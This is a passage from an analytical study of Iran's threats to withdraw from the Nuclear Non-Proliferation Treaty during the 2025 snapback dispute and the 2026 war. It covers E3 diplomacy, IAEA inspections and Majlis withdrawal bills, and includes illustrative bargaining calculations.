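Araghchi had written to Grossi on the first day of the attacks that Iran would take special measures to protect its nuclear materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer, but Iran declared none. In August, Tehran said it had no information "whatsoever" on whether the material was safe, and no plan to recover it without a guarantee against further attack (Soufan Center, 2025). Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association thought it likely that Iran had moved the 60 percent uranium into tunnels at Isfahan that were too deep for American bombs. Davenport (2025) explains in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* that American strikes had hit the tunnel entrance, making the uranium inaccessible.

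Iran could therefore bargain with information about where the uranium was, which it could not do in 2020. But the same facts weakened its threat to leave the treaty, because it had already ended the inspections that other governments cared about most.

### A stated condition and an offer

In July and August, Iranian officials described how they would respond if UN sanctions returned. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister who was negotiating with the Europeans, told reporters in July that Iran's retaliation for snapback could include leaving the NPT. He said that Iran had shown restraint after the attacks, but that he was "quite confident" it would not do so again if the E3 went ahead. He also said that Iran had no plan to build nuclear weapons. The Libertarian Institute, an American group that campaigns against US military intervention, reported his remarks in *Senior Iranian Official*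 (2025).

Manouchehr Mottaki, a member of the Majlis and former foreign minister, went further, telling the Iranian outlet Defapress that the Majlis was ready to withdraw from the treaty if the sanctions came back (Enoch, *Iran Threatens NPT Withdrawal If UN Sanctions Return*). *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) quotes him as saying that the Majlis had a "finger on the trigger" and needed "only 24 hours" to approve the steps.

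Gharibabadi, speaking for the government, said only that Iran *could* leave. Mottaki made a much firmer promise, but on behalf of a parliament that cannot send the withdrawal notice. Still, the condition was unusually clear by Iran's standards, and much clearer than Zarif's wording in 2020, because everyone would know on a particular date whether the sanctions had returned.

In July the E3 offered to extend the snapback deadline for a limited period (six months, according to Grajewski) if Iran resumed negotiations with the United States, restored full access for the IAEA and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. In a letter of 8 August, published by the UK government (2025), they explained that the extension would allow time to negotiate a new agreement while keeping the option of restoring sanctions. They noted that Iran had not answered and gave it until the end of August.

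In the same letter, the E3 wrote that Iranian officials' recent statements about withdrawing from the treaty called into question Iran's commitment to a peaceful nuclear programme. Iran was threatening to leave in order to prevent snapback, but the E3 cited the threat as part of their case for it.

Iran rejected the offer, arguing that the Europeans had no right to restore the sanctions, according to an AFP report on Space War. The refusal was consistent with that argument, since accepting would have meant agreeing to extend a power that Iran said did not exist. But by refusing, Iran gave up a delay in the sanctions it was threatening to leave the treaty over.

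Russia's draft resolution of 25 August suited Iran better, because it would have extended the deadline by six months without requiring anything of Iran on safeguards. The Soufan Center reported that the draft would also have barred the E3 from triggering snapback during those months. European and Iranian diplomats met in Geneva on 25 August and failed to agree. Iran then let inspectors into Bushehr, which neither Israel nor the United States had attacked and which had caused the least concern.

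### The thirty days

The E3 notified the Security Council on 28 August. In the statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office, they pointed out that the IAEA could not account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. The next day Britain's ambassador, speaking for all three, told reporters that the July offer was still open, according to *Stakeout of the E3 ahead of the UN Security Council Closed Consultations* (2025), from Germany's UN mission. Iran had thirty days in which its threat to leave the treaty could help change their minds.

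The Jewish Chronicle (2025), citing the Iranian news agency Tasnim, reported that by 29 August members of the Majlis were drafting a new motion to leave the NPT. One of them, Hossein-Ali Haji-Deligani, said, "These are the consequences of activating the snapback mechanism."

TRT World's *As snapback sanctions loom, Iran caught between defiance and diplomacy* (2025) reports that the Majlis met on 7 September to vote on possible withdrawal but postponed the decision because its National Security Commission had not finished a report. According to the article, Baghaei said the next day that Iran was a member of the NPT and committed to its safeguards agreement, and that only a limited number of people in parliament had raised the idea of leaving.

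Ten days after the E3's notice, the Majlis had not voted on the motion, although it needed only 24 hours to do so. The reason given was a missing committee report, but that cannot hold up a bill with double urgency. Either the motion did not have that status or the leadership of the Majlis preferred to wait.

On 9 September Araghchi and Grossi signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. They did not publish it, and they described it differently. Grossi said that it gave a clear understanding of the inspection procedures, while Araghchi told state television that the nature of the IAEA's access was still to be discussed. The November issue of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives the most detailed account. Inspectors would give ordinary advance notice before visiting sites that the attacks had not affected. For the damaged sites, Iran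 would first send a report on the facilities and the nuclear material in them "at the earliest possible time". According to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*, Grossi accepted that Iran would follow its "recently adopted internal procedures", presumably meaning approval by the Supreme National Security Council.

Haji-Deligani called the inspectors "Israel's spies", and other hardliners said the June law made the deal illegal. The E3 thought the deal was too weak because it set no dates for access to the bombed sites. On 10 September the IAEA gave notice of inspections at four unaffected facilities in Tehran, and the next day it gave notice of seven more at unaffected facilities in Isfahan. Iran at first let inspectors into only one of these facilities, the Tehran Research Reactor.

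Neither side moved far enough in the time left. The position when the thirty days ended was roughly this:

| What the E3 asked for | What Iran had done by late September |
|---|---|
| Talks with the United States | Said it was willing to meet at the UN; no negotiations had begun |
| Full access for the IAEA | Allowed inspections at Bushehr and the Tehran Research Reactor; none at any bombed site |
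| An account of the highly enriched uranium | Promised a report in Cairo, with no date; sent nothing |

Dawn's *Iran, E3 make little progress as renewed UN nuclear curbs loom* (2025) reported that ministers from Iran and the E3 talked on 17 September without much result. Two days later the Security Council voted on a South Korean draft to continue the sanctions relief. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported it, so it was five votes short and no permanent member needed to use a veto. On 26 September the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions' return until April 2026, and they came back on the night of 27 September, New York time.

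Each side blames the other for the failure. The E3 said that Iran "did not engage seriously". Araghchi said that he and the French had made progress on a framework but that France could not get American approval for it, and Pezeshkian said much the same. In *Is Iran Heading Toward Leaving the NPT?*, written for the Israeli research institute INSS a few days before the sanctions returned, Sima Shine thought that the least Washington and the E3 would accept was more than the most Tehran would offer. Her view fits the two governments' public positions, since the United States wanted Iran to give up enrichment altogether and Iran refused.

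### What Iran did next

On 26 September, about a day before the UN sanctions returned, Pezeshkian told reporters in New York that Iran would not leave the NPT over them. He was withdrawing a threat that Iran had first made almost a year earlier. He called the sanctions "unfair, unjust, and illegal", and three days later said that Iran would not bow to them.

He had plenty of critics at home. The editor of Kayhan, a conservative newspaper close to the Supreme Leader, wanted Iran to leave the treaty, arguing that twenty years of negotiation had not protected its nuclear sites. Some members of the Majlis wanted to go further and conduct a nuclear test. According to *Snapback*, a commentary by Darya Dolzikova for the London defence institute RUSI, lawmakers had reportedly finished drafting a withdrawal bill and could have put it to a vote. She expected any real decision to come from the Supreme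 National Security Council and ultimately from the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, but no decision to withdraw came.

The main argument for staying in the treaty was that leaving risked another war. Hadi Mohammadi, an Iranian affairs commentator, had told TRT World earlier in the month that part of the leadership did not want to escalate because leaving the NPT "could hand Israel a pretext for attack". Moderates also hoped that flexibility would prevent further damage to the economy. Shine pointed out that a notice of withdrawal would have left ninety days for more negotiation, as it did for North Korea in 1993. But Iran had been at war three months earlier, and its air defences were in poor condition.

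Iran had another, unstated reason to stay in the treaty. Russia and China were arguing that the sanctions had not legally returned. Leaving because of them would have undercut that argument, as it would have in 2020, and embarrassed the two governments most likely to ignore the sanctions.

Iran cut its cooperation with the IAEA again, though less than it claimed to. It said it would suspend the Cairo agreement but allowed ten more inspections in October and November, three at Bushehr and seven at other undamaged facilities in Tehran. Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) reported in mid-November that Iran was calling the agreement void, while the IAEA said it had received no official notice. On 20 November the Board asked Grossi to report on Iran's uranium stock and its compliance with the restored UN resolutions, and Iran then wrote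 to him that the Cairo agreement was terminated.

Even then, some inspections continued. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, records that inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once since the June attacks, except a power plant in the early stages of construction. They had not visited any of the bombed facilities. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, but the agency could not tell what it was for.

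In its letters that February, Iran used inspections rather than its treaty membership as leverage. It told the IAEA on 2 February that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while the threats against it continued, and that removing those threats would create the conditions for more cooperation. Grossi answered that Iran could not make its legal obligations conditional on an end to the threats. The United States had meanwhile massed forces in the region, and President Trump was threatening further military action. American and Iranian officials held indirect talks on 17 February and met again on 26 February, and Grossi attended both times to advise on verification. The negotiators had scheduled technical discussions in Vienna for the week beginning 2 March, but the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February.

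### Was the threat a bluff?

On the day of the E3's notice, Grajewski wrote that Iran's threat to leave "may be a bluff", or might at least matter less in practice than it appeared to. Iran had restricted the IAEA so severely since 2021, and even more after the June attacks, that she argued a formal exit might change little on the ground. She also thought the political consequences would be enormous. Withdrawal would probably end what diplomacy remained and increase calls in the West and Israel for military action, and Iranian leaders knew this.

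She argues, first, that leaving would do other governments little additional harm, since they had already lost the inspections, and second, that it would do Iran a lot of harm, so Iran probably would not leave. The loss of inspections supports only the first claim. If anything, it weakens the second, because a state that gives up little by leaving has less reason to stay. The danger of attack is what supports the second claim. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the first claim means that the opponent loses less if Iran leaves, and the second means that Iran is less likely to leave. Either is enough to make a concession look like a bad bargain.

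The first claim was strongest in August, when inspectors could reach only Bushehr. By February they had visited nearly all the undamaged sites, and leaving the treaty would have ended those visits. It would also have ended Iran's legal duty to account for the missing uranium, which was the basis for every IAEA request to see it. Grajewski was probably right that leaving would have made less practical difference than it seemed, but it would have made some, and that difference grew over the following months.

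The argument that the threat worked is that the E3 kept negotiating until the last week and offered to delay sanctions they could have restored at any time. Grajewski herself listed a lower risk of Iranian withdrawal among her reasons for an extension, so the threat influenced at least one analyst who wanted a softer policy. Someone in a European foreign ministry probably thought the same.

But the terms of the offer suggest that Iran's threats to leave the NPT did not prompt it. The E3 asked for talks, inspections and an account of the uranium. They did not ask Iran to promise to stay in the treaty, which would have been an obvious condition if they had made the offer to prevent an exit. The extension was also valuable to the E3 for other reasons. Without it they would lose snapback in October. With it they would have kept that power for another six months and got inspectors back into Iran.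 The October deadline would explain the July offer even if no Iranian official had ever mentioned leaving the treaty.

Iran's own conduct also weakens the view that its threat gained it something. Iran rejected the extension, so it did not treat the offer as a gain. In the Cairo agreement, the only one reached in those weeks, Iran made concessions while the E3's threat was in effect. TRT World's analysts saw the agreement as an attempt to stop snapback by meeting a European demand. On this evidence, the E3's threat influenced Iran more than Iran's influenced the E3, although neither threat got the other side to concede enough.

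The E3 had said for weeks that they would wait until the end of August and then act, and they did. Iran's threat may still have had a small effect that outsiders cannot see. Without it, the E3 might have acted in June or July.

"Bluff" may also be too simple a word, because some of the people who threatened to leave the treaty seem to have meant it, though they lacked the power to do it. Pezeshkian and Araghchi, who came closer to having that power, had been saying since July that Iran would remain a member. One faction really wanted to leave, and the government found the threat useful to mention while it negotiated.

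### What staying cost the next threat

In 2025, Iran passed up two clear occasions to leave the treaty within four months. After Israel and the United States bombed inspected nuclear sites in June, Iran suspended inspections but stayed in the treaty. Its officials had also threatened to leave if UN sanctions returned, but before that happened in September, the president ruled out leaving.

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much a missed condition can cost. Suppose a European official in August 2025 thought there was a 30 percent chance that Iran's leaders meant the threat, and that leaders who meant it would leave 80 percent of the time once the sanctions returned. Leaders who were bluffing would never leave. The official would then put the chance of an exit at 24 percent. When Iran stays, the official should revise the chance that the leaders meant it from 30 percent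 to about 8 percent:

- chance that they meant it and still stayed: 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06
- chance that they were bluffing and stayed: 0.70 × 1 = 0.70
- chance that they meant it, given that they stayed: 0.06 ÷ 0.76 = about 0.08

If the same situation arose again, the official would expect an exit about 6 percent of the time. An opponent who was almost willing to concede at 24 percent would have no reason to consider it at 6 percent.

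Iran also lost its relief from UN sanctions, which the threat to leave the treaty was best suited to protect. Before 28 August the threat was a deterrent, and the E3 could comply by doing nothing. Once the sanctions were back, any further threat would have to force their removal, which would require a Security Council vote that Britain, France or the United States could veto. Schelling's argument that compelling an action is usually harder than deterring one applies with some force here.

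That calculation assumed that the situation would stay the same, but it changed. Iran's leaders had stayed in the treaty partly to avoid giving Israel a pretext to attack, but Israel attacked anyway, while Iran was negotiating. From 28 February 2026 onwards, that reason for restraint was much weaker. Iran had also already suspended ordinary inspections, so it had fewer steps left to take short of withdrawal. An opponent judging only by Iran's record in 2025 would have expected it to stay again, but would have been less sure after considering how much Iran still stood to lose by leaving.

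## The withdrawal bills during the war of 2026

The attack of 28 February 2026 weakened the main argument in Tehran for staying in the NPT. Within a month a member of the Majlis put forward a bill to leave the treaty, and by October another member counted ten such bills. As far as public reporting shows, the Majlis had voted on none of them by early December, and the government had not sent a notice of withdrawal under Article X.

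Mojtaba Khamenei has succeeded his late father, Ali Khamenei, as Supreme Leader. Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, is secretary of the Supreme National Security Council. A different Rezaei, Ebrahim, is the spokesman of the Majlis's national security committee and has threatened withdrawal much more freely.

### Malek Shariati's bill

Malek Shariati, who represents Tehran, announced his bill on 28 March under the title "Support for the Nuclear Rights of the Iranian Nation". He wanted triple urgency, the fastest grade. The Iranian Labour News Agency reproduced his post on X in ILNA's *طرح سه‌فوریتی حمایت از حقوق هسته‌ای ملت ایران در مجلس*. The bill had three parts:

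1. Iran would declare its withdrawal from the NPT.
2. It would repeal its law on "reciprocal action" in implementing the JCPOA.
3. It would support a new international pact on peaceful nuclear technology with like-minded countries, such as members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS.

The second part would have changed little. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* dates that law to 2015, and Iran already held that the Security Council resolution behind the nuclear deal had expired in October 2025. The third part was meant to replace the nuclear cooperation that the NPT promises its members. But the treaty's supply rule would still bind Russia and China, the obvious suppliers in both groups. India and Pakistan belong to the Shanghai group and never joined the NPT, but neither is a likely source of reactors.

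That weekend the semi-official news agency Tasnim claimed that government bodies were "urgently" considering withdrawal, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran weighing possible withdrawal from Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The Foreign Ministry sounded calmer. Flatoff reported that its spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, confirmed that the bill existed and said the public and parliament were genuinely discussing membership, but repeated that Iran did not seek nuclear weapons. Iran also sent working papers to the treaty's review conference, which opened a month later.

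At first the war was enough to explain the delay. Iran International, an opposition outlet, reported in *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) that the Majlis had not convened since the strikes began and had no date for resuming. By the summer the Majlis was holding open sessions by video link, but the bill had still not advanced.

ILNA's *جلوگیری از مشاهده و امضای طرح NPT در سامانه مجلس* reported Shariati's own explanation, which he gave in one of those sessions on 28 July. He said he had uploaded the bill to the Majlis's electronic system about five months earlier, though it was actually four, and that his colleagues still could not open or sign it. He called this a breach of the Majlis's rules and of Article 85 of the constitution, which makes a member's mandate personal. He blamed the presiding board (the speaker and other officers who run the Majlis's business)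 and told them that they were not the members' boss.

Members could not introduce the proposal without signatures, so it was apparently not yet a bill four months after the press described it as one on the fastest possible track.

The presiding board's motives can only be inferred. Its head, the speaker Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, is also Iran's chief negotiator, according to UA.News' *Iranian parliament speaker threatens attacks on oil facilities in Gulf*. A vote to leave the treaty would have left him less room to negotiate, whereas he could release a bill he was holding back whenever it suited him. He may also have been following instructions from the Supreme National Security Council, but in either case the leadership was controlling the timing.

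### The June memorandum and its collapse

On 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war on all fronts, including Lebanon, and gave themselves sixty days to negotiate a final agreement. *Iran could pull out of NPT, change nuclear doctrine if U.S. attacks* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, describes how the memorandum broke down within three weeks. On 8 July the United States said it had hit more than 80 targets in southern Iran in response to Iranian attacks on merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and Iran fired on American positions in Bahrain and Kuwait. President Trump said he believed the memorandum was "over", although negotiations would continue.

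The withdrawal bill probably did little to bring about the June memorandum. Most members of the Majlis could not read the bill at the time, and Iran's grip on the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, gave Washington a far more pressing reason to settle.

On 8 July, Ebrahim Rezaei made a new threat, telling the Fars news agency that if the United States attacked again, Iran's options would include closing the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, at the mouth of the Red Sea, and leaving the NPT. He said withdrawal would "probably" go on the agenda and that the Majlis was ready to discuss it. But the United States had attacked that morning. Either those strikes did not count, and outsiders could not tell which strikes would, or they did count and Iran let them pass. Closing the strait would do other governments more immediate harm than leaving the treaty.

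The United States resumed its naval blockade of Iran's oil exports in July, and visible shipments have since fallen almost to zero, UA.News reported, citing the trade site OilPrice. The sixty days ended in mid-August without a final agreement.

### The push of August and September

DW reported that by 25 August lawmakers were talking about withdrawal again. On 12 September an unnamed lawmaker said that a triple-urgency bill was ready. The Iranian news site Tabnak called two members of the national security committee to check, and reported their answers in *کوثری*. Mohammad Esmail Kowsari said that he had heard of no such bill and that any such step would have to go through his committee. Vahid Ahmadi said that nobody had told the committee anything and that the Majlis was not sitting that week.

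Kowsari's point about procedure matters more than his surprise. Triple urgency is meant to let a bill skip the committee stage, so Kowsari, a senior member, was insisting on the step the sponsors wanted to avoid.

A week later, Mohsen Rezaei said that Iran could reconsider its membership if American and Israeli actions continued, but that it had made no decision, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Says US and Israel Could Push Tehran Towards NPT Exit* (2026). "Actions" could cover the blockade as well as air strikes, so the condition was about as loose as Zarif's "improper behavior" in 2020.

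Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), from Iran's state English-language channel, reported that lawmakers submitted a bill to the board on 20 September. Three days later, in an online session, Hossein-Ali Haji-Deligani, a backbencher who had also backed the motion of August 2025, asked the board to let members take it up. Mehr News' *حاجی دلیگانی* reports that he argued staying in the treaty brought Iran only harm and that the IAEA's Board had recently taken Iran's case to the Security Council. In 2019 President Rouhani had said that a referral to the Council might make Iran leave. By Haji-Deligani's account the referral had now happened, but he was still asking for the bill to be put on the agenda.

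At the end of September Ali Nikzad, a deputy speaker, said that the Majlis would consider withdrawal and debate the bill on the day it was formally introduced. *Иран задумался о выходе из Договора о нераспространении ядерного оружия* (2026), in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, adds that members also meant to study the international legal side. (It calls the draft "three-line", probably a slip for "triple-urgency", since the two words differ by one letter in Russian.) Nikzad's statement was a stronger signal than anything Haji-Deligani could send, because Nikzad sat on the presiding board. No report shows that the bill was then formally introduced.

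In *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему*, published in the Russian daily Izvestia, Melnikova (2026) wrote that nobody should expect an early exit and that Iran's partners Russia and China did not support one. Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* likewise reported that the Kremlin did not want Iran to leave. By leaving, Iran would therefore lose goodwill with the two governments it needs most in the Security Council.

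### From the Paydari Front to the Assembly of Experts

In the autumn the demand spread well beyond a few members of parliament. The former diplomat Hossein Mousavian collected examples in an article for *Middle East Policy*, and Tabnak published a long Persian version, *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است*. In September, 32 former officials from the Ahmadinejad and Raisi governments called for immediate withdrawal, and Haji-Deligani wanted Iran to test a nuclear weapon as soon as possible. In October Ebrahim Rezaei said members had signed ten withdrawal bills, which were under review.

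In a statement on 24 October, the Paydari Front, a hardline faction, called for withdrawal. It objected to the treaty's division between states with and without nuclear weapons and argued that the recent wars proved that Iran needed a nuclear deterrent. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) gives the fullest English account of that fortnight. Khatiri writes for the Middle East Forum, an American think tank hostile to Iran's government, but he quotes people on both sides.

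Mohsen Rezaei's statement on state television a week later attracted the most attention. He was explaining that Iran opened its talks with the United States by listing its rights. He said that a party to the NPT has 22 of them and that Iran would demand them for as long as it was a party. He said in passing that if the other side started another war, it was "unclear that we will remain in the NPT", and he added that Iran's nuclear doctrine had not changed. Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026) presents the remark about the NPT as a warning, but Khatiri thinks it was unconsidered and that Rezaei tried to take it back.

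Khatiri's reading fits the context better because Rezaei was using membership as an argument in the talks, which is a reason to stay. A state outside the treaty has no NPT obligation to refrain from enriching uranium, but it also can't claim rights under Article IV against other governments.

The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the next day that Iran was a member of the treaty and upheld its commitments, although Iran's top security official had just said that its membership was uncertain after a war. The statements do not strictly contradict each other, and together they amount to a fairly normal deterrent threat that Iran will stay in the treaty unless someone attacks it. It isn't clear that anyone in Tehran had planned this.

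The Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the Supreme Leader, added its support on 12 November. Azernews' *Iran considers leaving nuclear non-proliferation treaty* quotes its statement, which described examining withdrawal from the NPT, revising the country's defence doctrine and building up deterrence as "unavoidable necessities". The clerics called this a national demand and expected officials to respond under the guidance of the Supreme Leader. They asked officials only to examine withdrawal and left the decision to him. Three days later Qashqavi, a senior member of the Majlis, also called withdrawal a serious national demand, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

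Abolfazl Zohrevand, a lawmaker on the national security committee, told Russia's state news agency TASS that strikes and assassinations had "pushed" Iran out of the treaty and that no further announcement was necessary (*Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities*). This is legally wrong, because Iran has sent no notice of withdrawal. It is also poor bargaining, because a state that says it has already left can no longer threaten to leave.

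Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the same committee, described the real position in remarks reported on 23 November. The Majlis would pass a law by urgent procedure as soon as the Islamic Republic reached a decision, which had to come at the level of the state, he told Fars, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. The bills were drafted and registered. In the version that Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте* carried, the law would give the responsible officials "legal cover". Baghaei's reply appears in the same report. Nobody had taken a decision, he said, and Iran would keep its obligations while it remained a party. (The IAEA would dispute that, since inspectors have hardly worked in Iran since February.)

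Former foreign minister Manouchehr Mottaki admitted much the same when he claimed that all 290 members would sign a withdrawal bill if Khamenei agreed. These remarks and the bill that nobody could open make it unlikely that the Majlis could rush the country out of the treaty by accident, so other governments have less reason to fear an exit that the leadership did not plan. They have to estimate instead the intentions of Mojtaba Khamenei, who has a much shorter record than his father had.

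### The argument inside Iran

Supporters of withdrawal cite the attacks first. Ebrahim Rezaei wrote in March that the NPT "has brought us no benefit" because it neither protected Iran from nuclear powers nor stopped repeated strikes on its nuclear sites. By then, Tehran Times reported, the United States and Israel had hit the Natanz enrichment site again and fired projectiles near the Bushehr power plant at least three times. Although the treaty does not promise to protect members from conventional attack, Rezaei's complaint has force because Iran gave up a deterrent that might have protected it and was then bombed by the United States, one of the treaty's depositaries.

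Their other main charge is that inspections expose Iran to its enemies. *انتقاد از عملکرد آژانس به جامعه علمی رسید*, in the hardline daily Javan, accuses the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, of writing biased reports and of spying. It quotes Mahmoud Reza Aghamiri, a nuclear scientist who heads Shahid Beheshti University, as saying that Iran must reconsider its position if the NPT opens the way to espionage in its nuclear centres. But his first step would be to cut contact with Grossi, which Iran could do without leaving the treaty. This argument was stronger before June 2025, when inspectors were visiting the enrichment plants, than it is now that Iran keeps them out.

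Supporters also point to American conduct. Ebrahim Rezaei said the United States had left more than sixty international organisations and agreements, and asked why the West should object if Iran left one. Javan reports that more than 500 academics signed a statement that proposed examining withdrawal, and that a Friday prayer leader in Tehran put public support for a new nuclear doctrine above 70 percent. Javan cites no survey for that figure, so it is not a reliable measure of public opinion.

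Mousavian answers on strategic grounds and says he is not defending the treaty's double standards. If Iran left and also decided to build a bomb, he argues, it would become more vulnerable to attack well before it had a weapon that could deter one. It might lose valuable legal and diplomatic protection and still end up without a credible deterrent. He wants Iran to stay in the treaty and the nuclear powers to honour their promise to disarm.

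His argument concerns Iran leaving the treaty and deciding to build a bomb, but Iran might leave without building one. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the national security committee, warned that leaving could still suggest that Iran was moving towards a weapon, and that other governments could then act against it, whatever it intended. Khatiri, who reports this, also quotes Ali Jannati, a minister under Rouhani, who thought that even talking about withdrawal was wrong and would bring another war.

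The bills' supporters have strengthened this objection. In March Ebrahim Rezaei said that Iran's policy against nuclear weapons was unchanged, so a foreign government could still have read the bill as a protest. By the autumn the Paydari Front was demanding withdrawal and arguing for a nuclear deterrent in the same statement, and Haji-Deligani was backing both withdrawal and a nuclear test. After that, Iranian diplomats would find it very hard to persuade anyone that a withdrawal notice had nothing to do with a bomb.

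How much the signal would harm Iran depends on how likely an attack is anyway. Two readers disagreed about this in the comments on Tabnak's report of Haji-Deligani's bill, *طرح خروج از NPT روی میز هیأت‌رئیسه مجلس* (2026). One called withdrawal an official licence to attack Iran. The other asked whether Iran had not suffered the last two times, when its enemies attacked without a licence.

The second reader is right if another attack is coming whatever Iran does, because leaving the treaty would then add little danger. It was reasonable to expect such an attack in March, but less so in November, when Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) judged that the result of the American midterm elections had reduced the prospect of a new full-scale attack for now. Any such lull gives Iran some safety to lose again, which weakens both the case for leaving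 and the threat to leave. This one came when calls in Tehran to leave were loudest.

The analysts who spoke to DW in August concluded that the threat may be worth more than the act. Behrooz Bayat's warning about civilian nuclear cooperation is a reason not to leave, and Rahman Ghahremanpour's remark that withdrawal had never become policy suggests that successive governments have made a similar calculation. Iran can also make the threat repeatedly but can leave only once. However, a threat loses value if it is never carried out, and Iran's opponents can also see its reasons for staying.

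### A bill for automatic withdrawal

In late November Javan reported, in a single sentence, that the Majlis had registered a double-urgency bill for "automatic withdrawal" from the NPT. The idea came from the professors' branch of the Basij, a volunteer militia under the Revolutionary Guards. The trigger would presumably be another attack on Iran's nuclear sites, since most of the year's threats were tied to such an attack.

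No Iranian law can make the exit itself automatic, but a law could order the government to send its notice of withdrawal once a trigger occurred. The law would have to define that trigger, which would be difficult. A missile strike on Natanz would clearly qualify, but a projectile landing near Bushehr, a cyberattack or the murder of a scientist might not. If the law left such questions to the Supreme National Security Council, as the law of July 2025 let the council judge when inspections could resume, the leadership could still choose whether to send the notice, so the process would hardly be automatic.

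If the law removed the choice, it would address the main weakness in Iran's threats, which is that other governments have good reason to expect Iran to stay after it passed up three clear occasions to leave. Schelling argued that a government can make a threat believable by making it impossible to back down. Rouhani's government set a precedent of sorts when it carried out the nuclear law of December 2020 despite having opposed it.

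The earlier example, with the same invented losses (100 for an exit, 40 for a concession and 25 for a strike), shows what such a law might do.

| Situation | Wait | Concede | Strike | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law: exit 50 percent likely if the opponent waits, 10 percent after a strike | 50 | 40 | 35 | Strike |
| Law: exit 20 percent likely if the opponent waits, 60 percent after a strike | 20 | 40 | 85 | Wait |
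| Law, but exit still 50 percent likely if the opponent waits, and an exit after a strike costs only 20 | 50 | 40 | 37 | Strike |

In the second row, the law deters the strike. But because it ties withdrawal to an attack, it also implies that Iran will stay in the treaty if it is not attacked. The opponent's best option is then to wait without conceding anything. An automatic law might therefore protect Iran's nuclear sites, but it would do nothing to lift the blockade.

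The third row shows how the law could fail. An attacker that expected to destroy most of the programme would worry less about Iran leaving the treaty afterwards, because Iran would have little left to build a bomb with. If the attacker also thought Iran was likely to leave anyway, a belief that the other bills and the Paydari Front's statement encourage, it would have a reason to strike first and strike hard. Once damage to one building had triggered the withdrawal, the law would add no penalty for hitting ten more, and the notice period would give the attacker a further reason to continue.

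The law would probably make Iran's threat to withdraw more believable, and would be most useful against a limited strike by a government that still valued Iran's membership. It seems much less useful against Israel, which has never joined the treaty and has twice shown that it will attack. A registered bill is not binding until the Majlis passes it and the Guardian Council approves it, and the leadership can leave it unenacted, as it did with Shariati's.

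### What Iran asked for and what it received

Many of the 2026 proposals set no condition for staying in the treaty, so they were not exit threats in the strict sense. Shariati's bill would have withdrawn Iran unconditionally, and Haji-Deligani wanted to leave because he considered membership harmful. An unconditional bill can produce a concession only if someone with authority offers to drop it in return, and no report shows an Iranian official doing so. Ebrahim Rezaei in July and Mohsen Rezaei in October set the clearest conditions, and both in effect demanded that nobody attack Iran again.

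On other subjects Iranian officials stated their terms plainly. Sputnik's *Iran Refuses IAEA Inspections Until Attacks on Nuclear Facilities Are Condemned* (2026) reported that Mohammad Eslami, head of the atomic energy organisation, had ruled out inspections until the IAEA condemned the attacks. Qalibaf set out his position at a press conference on 1 December, describing the situation as "neither war nor peace", as the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Iran to take action if US refrains from ending blockade, accepting conditions* (2026). The next day Behnam Saeedi, secretary of the Majlis's national security committee, listed terms at a parliamentary meeting in Moscow, according to the state-linked Young Journalists Club.

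| Official | What Iran wanted | What Iran held out in return, or threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Mohsen Rezaei, 31 October | No new war | Remaining in the NPT, by implication |
| Eslami, 29 November | IAEA condemnation of the attacks | Inspections |
| Qalibaf, 1 December | An end to the blockade and acceptance of Iran's conditions | Dialogue; otherwise nobody else would export oil from the Gulf |
| Saeedi, 2 December | An end to the war, the blockade and unilateral sanctions, and respect for Iran's legal rights | A quick return to normal in the Strait of Hormuz |

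Saeedi belongs to the committee that would handle a withdrawal bill, and in his reported remarks he offered shipping through Hormuz and did not mention the treaty. This is probably the best indication of how Iranian officials rank their sources of leverage. Closing the strait hurts importing countries within days, and Iran can reopen it just as quickly. Leaving the NPT would work more slowly and be much harder to reverse.

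There is no public evidence that anyone conceded anything to keep Iran in the treaty. The June memorandum brought a few weeks of relief from the US blockade, which Washington resumed when the agreement collapsed, but Iran had the strait to offer in return. In early December the blockade was still in force, and the IAEA had not condemned the attacks in terms that satisfied Eslami. A condemnation would need the approval of the Board, where the United States and its allies have usually had a majority.

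It is harder to judge whether the threats deterred attacks, because a successful threat would be followed by no attack. By early December the United States and Israel had not launched another attack on the scale of February's, and Mohsen Rezaei's warning might have contributed. The blockade, the elections and the danger to Gulf oil are all better explanations, and the American strikes of July show that talk of leaving the treaty did not prevent smaller attacks. Iran International has since carried a report that Trump is threatening strikes in the new year. If he carries them out, the condition that Rezaei set on television will have been met, and Khamenei will have to decide whether to leave the treaty.

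## What the threats did to the treaty

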